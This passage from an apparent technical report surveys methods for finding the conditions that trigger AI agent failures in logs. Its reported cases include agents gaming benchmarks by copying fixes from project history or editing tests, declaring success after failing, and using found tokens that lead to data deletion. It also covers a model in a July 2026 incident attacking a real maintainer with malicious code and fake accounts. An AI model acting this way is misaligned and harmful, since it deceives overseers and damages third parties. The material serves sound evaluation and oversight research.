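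Repeated attempts at the same task complicate this. Suppose the log has 1,000 tasks with 100 attempts each, and all 60 failures with an expired credential came from one task. Every feature of that task, including the user's name, then occurs in all 60 failures, which represent only one failing situation. Shuffling individual runs would greatly overstate the rule's certainty, so the analyst should shuffle whole tasks and report how many different tasks support each rule.

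The most convincing check tests the rules on data left out of the search. An analyst can search half of the tasks and test the 20 best rules on the other half. The correction then covers only 20 tests, so the significance threshold is 0.25% instead of 3 in 10 million. In the example, if the 60 failures come from many tasks, the second half should contain about 500 runs with an expired credential. About 30 of these should fail, compared with one at the average failure rate. Confidence usually falls somewhat on the new data, because a search favours rules that fit the first half partly by chance. Splitting the data leaves only about 100 of the 200 failures for the search. Sandbox testers can avoid this by generating new runs for the second step, which carmakers cannot do as cheaply with real traffic.

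### Uses on agent logs

As of December 2026, these methods have rarely been used on agent logs, and no published study seems to have applied association rules, subgroup discovery or PRIM to them to find triggering conditions. In their log-analysis survey, Wang and colleagues compare 47 studies that mine agent logs and classify only three as purely statistical. One measures leaks of private information, and another measures the quality of agents' work. The third, which is about finding the causes of failures, is the closest to the methods described here.

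That study, *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), adapts a debugging method that scores lines of code. The researchers started from 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which human experts had marked the decisive error. They repeated each task 20 times and scored each action by how often it occurred in failed and successful attempts. The score is based on the average of coverage and confidence, which for the expired credential would be (30% + 6%) ÷ 2, or 18%. Further terms adjust for how active each agent is and how often it repeats itself.

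The highest-scoring action was the decisive error in 54 of the 184 cases, or 29%. A random choice was right 14% of the time. Judges based on GPT-4o, an older model, were right in at most 20% of cases, even when given the correct answer to the task. Another formula, which needs successful attempts for comparison, was right in 2% of cases because some tasks had no successful attempts. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly to repeat the task and summarise the logs.

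Ge and colleagues were looking for a wrong action. Their design would not reveal a condition in the task itself that triggers failure, because all attempts at a task share the same request, files and permissions. A condition present in every run has a lift of exactly 1, however dangerous it is.

*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also compares runs across tasks, in order to improve the written instructions that agents follow. In one example, an agent imported a document through one database connection and then searched for it through a second, where the document was not visible. The researchers traced this failure to a gap in the instructions, which they filled. The agent had failed in the same way on another task that was not used in the analysis, and it succeeded on that task with the new instructions.

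Other studies compare how often a pattern occurs in failed and successful runs, without searching through combinations. *Gym-Anything* (2026) analyses 2,981 runs, of which 2,280 failed. Agents gave up on the graphical interface and switched to other tools in 38% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. About 87% of the runs with such a switch failed, compared with 76% of all runs. The lift is therefore only 1.13, although no condition can have a high lift when most runs fail.

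Some researchers use regression, which weights each feature of a run by how well it predicts the outcome. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) includes pairs of behaviours that occur together. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a version that pushes most weights to zero, leaving a short list of features. For one set of coding runs, a leading predictor of success is whether the agent reached the submission step, but an agent that never submits has already failed, so the feature is a symptom. Task difficulty can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that in an earlier analysis of 9,374 runs, the known link between long runs and failure reversed once difficulty was taken into account.

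In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) used the Apriori algorithm to find association rules in bug reports covering 385 faults in agent software, keeping rules with a confidence of at least 30%. One rule linked installation errors to changes in other software that the agent depended on, with a confidence of 93% (26 cases). Such changes caused 22% of all faults, so the lift is about 4. Because the data contains only faults and no successes, the rules can link symptoms to causes but can't show which conditions make failure more likely.

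Many developers now ask a language model to find these conditions instead of counting. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a model to compare failed and successful runs, find the earliest decision where they diverged, and write a general rule. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generates new test environments instead of mining existing logs, and turns 1,244 explained failures into 536 descriptions. In one, the agent hands a customer over to a human and then omits the closing steps that the task requires.

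A language model can identify a condition that no variable in the database captures, as the Bosch experts did. But a rule it writes after reading two runs has a support of only one. A scanner can then check the other 99,998 runs for that condition and count how often it occurs in failed and successful runs.

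## Finding failures that no label names

To find a failure rule, a program needs runs that someone has already labelled as failed. An unknown failure usually has no label, and its runs may count as successes. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems, some agents ran "git log", which lists a project's recorded changes, and copied the official fix they found there. The copied fixes passed the tests, so a search for failure rules would have linked the command to success.

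A judge can miss this too. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the agent's behaviour looked suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the trick, the model flagged the command immediately.

### What judges overlook

One command and one judge are weak evidence, and programmers often have legitimate reasons to read a project's history. Judges can also do well with fairly general instructions. In another test, Zhong and colleagues asked several models to look for cheating in the runs of coding agents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the runs with cheating. However, its instructions included the rule that changing the tests always counts as cheating, and changing the tests is one of the most common forms of cheating in those runs.

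The researchers then added six real examples of cheating to the instructions. GPT-4.1, an older model, improved from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on particular tricks instead of reasoning more broadly. If so, listing more known failures could make a good judge worse at noticing unknown ones.

Agents can also persuade judges to excuse misbehaviour. Saxena reports that when an agent gamed its score and gave a sophisticated justification, the judge frequently accepted it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tested 22 models on 3,010 labelled samples, found a consistent trade-off between missed misbehaviour and false alarms, so stricter judges will tend to raise more false alarms.

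### How Hodoscope ranks actions

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find actions that are common in one group of runs and uncommon in others. A person then decides whether those actions are misbehaviour. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. The method assumes that misbehaviour is seldom spread evenly across groups. For example, a strong model may find a loophole that weaker ones miss.

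The tool works in five steps:

1. Summarize each action. A language model writes one short line about what the agent did and another about why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Displaying lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", with the reason "For inspecting surrounding logic".
2. Embed the summaries. A second model turns each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
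3. Project them to two dimensions. An algorithm called t-SNE draws a map on which similar actions are close together. It temporarily duplicates points from the smaller groups so that the largest group does not dominate the layout.
4. Compare densities. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. Rank the actions for a person to review.

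The density difference for group g at a point p on the map is:

Δg(p) = fg(p) − (sum of fh(p) over every other group h) ÷ (K − 1)

Here fg is the density of group g, and K is the number of groups. If three models have densities of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.04 at one point on the map, the difference for the first model is 0.12 − 0.03, or 0.09. Each density is relative to the size of its group, so a model doesn't stand out merely because it has more runs. The map shows positive differences in red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

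To rank actions, the tool converts each action's density difference into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. If a reviewer has just seen a "git log" command, another one with a weight of 1 but a distance of only 0.1 scores 0.1. An action elsewhere on the map with a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 2 scores 0.8. The reviewer therefore sees a different behaviour next instead of 50 versions of the same one.

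### Results on three benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. On SWE-bench, they examined iQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose original evaluation had left later fixes visible in the project history. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In Commit0, agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's makers have removed from a project.

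To measure the effort saved, the researchers wrote strict rules defining confirmed misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They counted how many actions a reviewer would need to read before reaching the first confirmed case. The figures are averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

| Benchmark | Group examined | Compared with | Share of confirmed cases | First case, full method | First case, no comparison of groups | First case, random order |
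|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | 17.3% | 1st | 1st | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4th | 62nd | 91st |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | 4 other models | 3.3% | 3rd | 4th | 29th |

The full method reaches the first case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than reading in random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, the tool did about as well when it picked actions from the crowded parts of a single group's map.

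Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the first case dropped from 3rd to 31st place without them. The raw text of an action is full of names from the project, so actions can be grouped by project instead of by purpose. The irrelevant distant car caused a similar problem when researchers clustered highway scenarios.

These ranks assume that the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight, which the judge in the opening example did not. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only about one of the first 20 actions was a confirmed case. A person looking at the map has an extra clue, because a cluster of history searches by a single model is odder than one such search. Zhong and colleagues needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery, but they used their own tool, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench.

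### The flaw in Commit0

The Commit0 result is the most convincing of the three because the flaw was new. The benchmark strips out most of a project's code, but the agents' copies still included the project's full history. MiniMax-M2.5 had a cluster of history commands that set it apart from the other models. When the researchers read some of them, they saw that the agent had found the original code and copied it.

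OpenHands, which had run the evaluation, fixed the problem by copying each project without its history (Neubig, 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*). MiniMax-M2.5's score then fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if the model now had to write the code itself.

Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each, which Neubig takes as a sign that they had used the history to some degree, but that evidence is weaker. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were only 16 tasks. If so, each of the four solved two fewer tasks after the fix, which can easily happen on a second attempt, while MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, even became faster after the fix.

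Nobody lost data here, but an agent that takes any available route to a passing test could do damage elsewhere. The researchers do not use SOTIF terms, but in those terms the tendency would be the functional insufficiency and the exposed history would be the triggering condition.

### What Hodoscope can miss

The tool needs a comparison group in which the behaviour is less common. If every model on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the density difference would have been close to zero. A behaviour seen in only one run may not form a visible cluster. GPT-5's 26,375 actions on impossible tasks included 297 confirmed cases, and a single case would have contributed 1/297 as much to the density. The ranking also favours actions far from those already chosen, which could help surface an isolated case. But ranking by distance alone, without density weighting, put the first case on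 ImpossibleBench 149th on average, later than in random order.

The summaries leave out file names so that similar actions end up close together, but this can hide a failure when the name is what makes an action harmful. For example, deleting an old storage volume and deleting one with live data could both become "Deleted a storage volume". Because the tool treats each action separately, it could also overlook damage from an unusual sequence of ordinary steps.

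Many distinctive clusters are harmless, as when one model debugs in a different way. Zhong and colleagues accept this because they want a person to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Computing for the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost only about $35. At that rate, 50,000 runs of 50 actions each would cost about $7,400, though cheaper models found the first case almost as quickly.

### Proposing hypotheses and testing them

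Hodoscope shows people where to look, while *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a system from Scale AI, also does much of the interpretation. It divides the work among several language-model agents. Scouts read small samples, typically 50 to 200 runs, and propose hypotheses about what the tested agent does. Investigators each test one hypothesis on the whole log or a large part of it, and mark it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An orchestrator decides which hypotheses to pursue and writes the report. Each finding comes with an estimate of how common the behaviour is and a list of runs as evidence.

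Scouts are also told to look for omissions, which are hard to search for because a step that never happened leaves no text. The suggested workaround is to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, search for that text, and compare runs with and without it.

The division of labour guards against the weakness of rules that a model writes after reading two runs, because no finding is confirmed until an investigator has done the counting. But counting costs money, and on one benchmark a budget of $10 or $25 per analysis ran out before any investigator had started, so the reports contained only untested findings.

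Small samples usually miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 run in 10,000, a sample of 200 runs has a 2% chance of containing it. Scouts can search the full log by keyword or meaning, but they first have to think of something to search for. The three logs used to compare Insights Generator with other systems contained only 236 to 296 runs each, so its performance on failures that rare is unknown.

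### Silent failures

*Insights Generator*, a June blog post by Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026), includes the system's findings on AppWorld, which Scale AI describes as a benchmark of multi-step tasks in apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agent declared success at the end of 50 of the 51 runs with a wrong result. In 96% of the failed runs, it had checked whether its calls to the apps went through, but not whether it had done what the user wanted.

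AppWorld's grading had already marked those 51 runs as wrong, but the labels did not show how the agent had behaved. Without that grading, a tester who trusted the agent's own reports would have counted 50 of the 51 failures as successes.

Runs that might have passed can also contain failures. On SimpleQA Verified, a question-answering benchmark, an agent went to the website that hosts the benchmark and downloaded the correct answer. According to Manglik and colleagues, this happened too rarely to make the average score look unusual.

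Users' reactions can help reveal failures when no grading exists. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search users' responses to answers for signs of unknown misbehaviour. Sandbox runs usually have no real users, so this signal is available mainly after release.

### Did the reports help?

To test whether the reports were useful, Manglik and colleagues asked 12 professional engineers to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The engineers had up to 90 minutes and could change the agent's instructions and control code but not its model. Six received a report from Insights Generator. The other six received one from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which the researchers had set up with similar scout and investigator roles. None knew which system had written their report.

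The unmodified agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. Engineers with an Insights Generator report raised this to 57.4% on average, and those with a Claude Code report raised it to 43.2%. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). No engineers worked without a report, so it is impossible to tell how much of the first group's 30.4-point gain they would have achieved without one.

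A second study found almost none of the large gain seen on spreadsheets. It used APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks in law, banking and consulting, and the unmodified agent solved 19.44% of them. Agents modified by eight engineers with Insights Generator reports averaged 20.49%, and those modified by eight engineers with Claude Code reports averaged 18.40%.

The June post says that "IG led on every evaluation setting", but also that human experts rated IG and its closest rival about equally. The paper's abstract more cautiously calls the findings "comparable in detection coverage to competing approaches". To measure coverage, the researchers pooled all systems' findings and counted how many each report touched on.

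| Benchmark | Insights Generator | Claude Code with several agents | Trace2Skill, another rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| APEX-Agents | 100% | 97% | 97% |

This measure is generous, because a report gets credit for citing just one of the runs behind a finding. It also excludes anything that all the systems missed. Still, coverage is the more relevant result for discovering unknown failures, and Insights Generator has no clear advantage in it. The system is stronger at explanation, and judges preferred its reports for describing the mechanism behind a behaviour more precisely. Twelve human experts gave it slightly higher marks for depth and evidence but lower marks for correctness. Its overall average was 4.25 out of 5, against 4.22.

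Manglik and colleagues also tried cheaper statistical methods on the same logs. One program ranked tool calls, error messages and phrases by how much more often they occurred in failed runs. Another tested 40 to 60 features and looked for subgroups where failures were concentrated, like the rule searches described earlier. Two more versions had a language model write up statistical results or a selection of runs. In 48 comparisons, judges never preferred these reports to one from Insights Generator.

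That result counts less against statistics than it seems to, because the judges rated reports rather than counting true discoveries. They also seem to reward quantity. When the researchers deleted findings that a checking model had rated as unsupported, the judges preferred the longer, uncorrected report in 13 of 16 comparisons. Across all the systems' reports on the first two benchmarks, the checking model rated about 82% of findings as fully supported by the runs they cited, so anyone using such a report should read the cited runs before acting on it.

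### Grouping explanations of robot failures

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) starts from recordings of failures and looks for their unlabelled causes. A model that can read images looks at frames from before and after each failure and writes an explanation. A second model sorts the explanations into groups several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It then assigns each recording to a group, or marks it as an outlier if none fits.

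On 100 simulated failures of kitchen robots, the method's groups covered all eight types of failure that experts had defined. A common text-clustering method covered them less well when applied to the same explanations, and it grouped the explanations by shared words such as "mug", "pot" and "sink". On 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, the first method's groups closely matched an official US list of pre-crash situations.

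The explanations are the weakest part of the method. A judge found that they agreed with the experts' reasons in 76% of simulated failures but only 57% of failures with real robots. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. A neat group of wrong explanations would look as convincing as a group of correct ones.

Their most useful test involved a robot that drove through offices. Its collisions fell into groups involving features such as glass doors, featureless walls and thin protruding objects, which in SOTIF terms are candidate triggering conditions. The researchers collected 40,000 additional training samples from places with such features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. When they instead collected the same number of samples evenly across the environment, the rate was 34%.

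Without that test, the groups would have been little help in estimating risk, because recordings of failures don't show how often the robot passed a glass door safely.

### Searching for a described behaviour

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, originally relied on the user's idea of what to look for. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that the user enters an intuitive description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and Docent turns it into detailed criteria that a judge can apply to many runs. Zhong and colleagues contrast Hodoscope with Docent and Inspect Scout because those tools help once an investigator has a behaviour in mind, while Hodoscope is meant to suggest what to look for.

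That contrast has since weakened. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes an assistant that can sort failures into ever narrower groups and compare failed runs with successful ones on the same task. The user does not have to name the failure modes in advance, but should define what a failure is. A run in which the agent passes by copying the official fix would not appear among the failures unless someone had also asked about successful runs.

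Docent has also helped to find conditions that make agents fail. In Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, it revealed that InterCode, a set of hacking exercises, lacked software packages the agents tried to use. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page summarizes a later case, in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Docent traced the lower score to time limits. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one.

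### From a behaviour to its condition

The examples above differ in whether they find an unfamiliar behaviour or the condition that triggers it.

| Example | Unfamiliar behaviour | Condition | Evidence for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copying code from the project's history | History within reach | Score fell when OpenHands removed the history |
| AppWorld | Declaring success after failing | None identified | None |
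| Office robot | None, since collisions were already known | Glass doors, bare walls, thin objects | Training on such places reduced failures |
| InterCode | None, since the failures were already known | Missing software packages | Success rate rose when Transluce added them |

Comparing runs in Commit0 could not have revealed the condition, because agents could access the history in every run. The researchers found the behaviour first and used it to work out what had made it possible. MiniMax-M2.5's cluster showed which model exploited the flaw most but did not help locate the flaw.

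Hodoscope can examine a condition directly by comparing groups that differ in that condition instead of in model. On ImpossibleBench, the same model worked on possible and impossible tasks, so any behaviour distinctive to the impossible tasks was probably a response to the impossibility. But somebody had to suspect that impossibility mattered and create the two groups. A tester with 100 recorded conditions could draw 100 such maps, though many would show differences unrelated to safety.

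Another way is to turn the new behaviour into a label. Suppose a reviewer of the earlier log of 100,000 runs notices a cluster of runs in which agents use access tokens they found outside their task. A judge can then check every run for this behaviour. If it finds 90 cases, 72 of them among the 1,000 runs with an expired credential, the rule "expired credential → use of a found token" has a confidence of 7.2% and a lift of 80. Only 48 of the runs with both an expired credential and a working token ended with deleted data, so the new label adds at least 24 near misses that had counted as successes under the deletion label.

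## Telling a cause from a correlate

A developer can use a rule with a lift of 80 to decide where to look, but not what to change. If agents often fail when they encounter an expired credential, the credential may be the cause, or expired credentials may just be common in neglected projects, where agents fail for other reasons. In the second case, renewing every credential wouldn't prevent the failures. Corrections for multiple testing only reduce the risk that a pattern is due to chance, so a mined rule that passes them is still a hypothesis about the cause.

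### How a link can reverse

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome. Suppose a log contains 2,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and a search links long runs to failure.

| Tasks | Short runs that fail | Long runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Hard | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

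Long runs fail more than twice as often as short ones overall, but half as often when the tasks are equally difficult. This happens because 90% of the long runs are on hard tasks and 90% of the short runs are on easy ones, so the overall difference mostly reflects task difficulty. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A developer who cut runs short based on the overall failure rates might make the agent worse.

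To correct for difficulty, an analyst can calculate how often short and long runs would fail on the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks were easy and half were hard, short runs would fail (2% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 11% of the time, and long runs would fail (1% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 5.5% of the time. The evidence comes mainly from the hard tasks, because the long runs on easy tasks had only one failure, which is too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

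It makes sense to hold difficulty fixed because it is set before the run begins. Holding fixed something that happens after the condition can hide a real cause. Suppose an expired credential makes agents search for tokens, and the search leads them to delete data. Agents that search delete data about equally often whether or not the credential had expired, and agents that don't search rarely delete anything. An analyst who split the log by "searched for a token" would conclude that the expired credential was harmless, even though it caused searches that led to deletions.

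### Length and failure in 9,374 coding runs

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined this link between length and failure in 9,374 runs by 19 agents. Nearly all the agents had attempted the same 500 programming tasks, once each.

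For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that few agents could solve, so task difficulty might explain the whole difference. The researchers therefore compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks, and averaged 44.0 steps across all 416, against 39.6 for failed runs.

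That makes length a poor warning sign, but it doesn't show that longer runs help. The comparison within tasks is between different agents, and the agents that succeed on a given task tend to be the stronger ones, which may also be more thorough. The researchers had only one run per agent and task, so they could not compare long and short runs by the same agent on the same task.

The same doubt applies to a more promising finding in the study. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. These habits hardly changed from task to task, so they reflect the agent rather than the task. A stronger model may read more code first and also solve more tasks for unrelated reasons. To find out whether reading first helps, someone would have to make one agent do it and rerun the tasks.

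Lumping different failures together can also mislead. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 failed coding runs. Repeated, confused attempts at a fix made up 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of the runs and 52.9% in the longest. Failures in which the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it stayed at 10% to 11% regardless of run length.

Some behaviors that look like causes of failure don't even correlate with it. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded. Someone who read only the failed runs could easily have blamed the retries.

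### Rerunning with one circumstance changed

Splitting a log can control only for confounders that somebody recorded, such as difficulty. A randomized experiment also controls for unrecorded ones. If a developer generates new tasks and puts an expired credential into a randomly chosen half, neglected projects and every other unrecorded factor will be about equally common in both halves.

A sandbox allows a more direct test of a logged run, because the run can be restarted from a saved state with one circumstance changed. Carmakers cannot do this on the road. The Bosch researchers who suspected traffic density, for example, could not send their car down the same motorway in the same light with half the traffic. They could have rebuilt the scene in a simulator, but only by modelling the road, the other cars and the lidar. An agent's run does not need to be rebuilt this way because it originally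 took place in the sandbox.

The method, counterfactual replay, has five steps:

1. Freeze the prefix, which is everything up to the point where the condition appears: the files, the agent's context and the state of its tools.
2. Make two versions that differ only in whether the condition is present.
3. Let the agent continue many times from each version.
4. Compare the failure rates and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
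5. Reduce the condition to the smallest form that still produces the failure.

In 48 runs of the invented log, an agent with an expired credential and a working token in reach deleted live data. Suppose one of these agents met the credential error at step 6 and deleted the data at step 20. A replay from step 19 would start too late, because by then the agent has the token and a plan. Decisive errors often come early. In the 1,184 failed command-line runs examined in *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the runs could no longer recover by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

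The tester therefore freezes the run just before step 6. Continuing 100 times with the expired credential leads to 60 deletions, and continuing 100 times with a valid one leads to 2. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

This gives a range of 48 to 68 percentage points. With only ten runs of each version, and six failures in one and none in the other, a formula suited to small samples gives a range of 20 to 83 points. That is still enough to conclude that the credential matters, but not how much.

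Weak effects take far more runs to confirm. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version. For the common condition described earlier, which raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the tester would need almost 80,000 runs of each.

The original run should not count towards either rate, because the tester picked it for having failed. If the agent fails in only 1 of 100 unedited replays, either the original failure was bad luck or the replays did not restore everything that mattered.

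### Shrinking the condition

The replay shows that the credential matters in this scene, but other circumstances may matter too. Suppose the scene has eight unusual circumstances. The tester can remove some of them, rerun the agent, and put them back only if the failures stop. Programmers use a similar procedure, delta debugging, to shrink an input that crashes a program. The tester has to run the agent several times at each stage because, unlike most program crashes, its failures may not recur on every run.

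| Version of the scene | Failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| All eight circumstances | 12 |
| Without the deadline, the full disk, a colleague's note and the user's impatient tone | 11 |
| Also without the old software version and the word "temp" in the volume's name | 13 |
| Also without the token | 0 |
| Token put back, credential made valid | 0 |

The expired credential and the token remain. Together they are sufficient in a statistical sense, since they keep the failure rate near its original level, although the agent still behaves well in two runs out of five. Twenty runs per version are enough here because the effect is so large. If the true failure rate were still 60%, the chance of five or fewer failures would be about 0.2%.

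The tester can then vary the form of each remaining part. If the agent also looks for tokens after a mistyped password or a missing permission, the real condition is any failed login, which is more common than an expired credential and needs a broader fix. If the agent looks for tokens only when the error message suggests trying other credentials, rewording one message might be enough.

### What can spoil a replay

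A snapshot restores the files in a sandbox, but it does not unsend an email, reset a remote server's records or bring back an older version of a model that the provider has since updated. The delay before a replay can also change the result. If the token in the example was valid for one hour and the tester replays the run the next day, the deletions will stop for a reason that has nothing to do with the credential. Replaying the unedited version alongside the edited one reveals the problem, because the deletions stop in both.

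Edits can also make a scene implausible. Suppose the tester changes the login error into a success but keeps the agent's next message, which complains about the error. The agent then continues from a history that contradicts itself, and any change in its behaviour may come from the contradiction. It is safer to make the edit where the condition enters and discard everything the agent wrote afterwards. The tester can also try a dummy edit, such as renaming an unrelated file. If that changes the failure rate too, the agent is sensitive to more than the condition under test.

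Causes are harder to identify when any one of several conditions is enough to produce the failure. Suppose two files each contain a working token. Removing either one leaves the failure rate at 60%, because the agent finds the other. A tester who removes one condition at a time will therefore conclude that neither token matters, even though removing both lowers the rate to 2%. Testers can guard against this mistake by removing all the suspected conditions together and then adding them back one by one.

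Shrinking has the same weakness. It ends with whichever token the tester happened to keep, and deleting only that token won't fix the failure. Replaying the full original scene after the repair would show that the agent still fails.

### The replays of the July incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post by AISI (2026), states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

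AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Both conditions were part of the standard set-up, so comparing the nine runs with the other 34 could not have singled out either one. Yet the model could not have reached the maintainer without internet access.

Another possible cause was the model's false belief that the people it was targeting were simulated. During the run, it had written that they were simulated and called them "personas". If this belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

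*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replay. In long runs, software periodically replaces the history with a summary to fit the model's context. The researchers summarized the run up to just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited that summary, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool responses.

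The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers averaged over random selections of mutually compatible edits. Starting from the same edited summaries, they also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

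With about four edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They find this concerning, although they note that such a rule would usually be in the developer's or user's instructions rather than in a summary. For finding causes, the drop in attacks matters as much as the attacks that remained, because the prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12% (with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%), whereas the facts about the maintainer had no visible effect.

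So the attack did not depend on the false belief, at least from that point in the run. The belief may still have contributed in July, because either it or a strong tendency to finish the task could have been enough on its own. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours completing tasks led to the attack, but they call their evidence indirect.

They also found signs that the model's plan to attack led it to believe the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave invalid reasons, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. A search of the logs might well have ranked "states that the target is simulated" as a leading condition for attack,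 but a developer who fixed only that would have prevented fewer attacks than expected.

The replays started from a summary taken from a run that was about to attack, so every continuation inherited the plan, which limits what the replays can show. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. In a separate test of 100 simulated scenarios, which began with failed attempts at an exercise rather than an attack in progress, one of the five, GPT-5.5, never delivered an attack, and another, Mythos 5.1, delivered one in 0.3% of runs. The inherited plan may account for much of the difference between the replays and this test. It can't fully explain the behavior of Mythos 5, which attempted to deliver an attack in 60% of its runs in the same test.

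When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in those scenarios, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm. This suggests that the absence of obstacles is another triggering condition. A tester could check this by removing the obstacles and replaying the scenarios.

Models are harder to compare when they are aware of being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware that it was in a simulation. In 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain this.

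Replay also reveals little about the root cause. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning in a related incident but could not identify a single one.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Järviniemi and colleagues changed the facts within a fixed scene, while *ProbeAgent* keeps the suspected trigger and changes the scene. After a failed run, a language model writes an explanation of the error, where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and how to correct it. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that contain the same condition in a different setting.

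Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. A sibling task might involve querying a database and saving the result in another format. The same agent attempts the sibling, and a judge decides whether the error has recurred. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the system attributes it to the agent rather than to a peculiarity of the first task.

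Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
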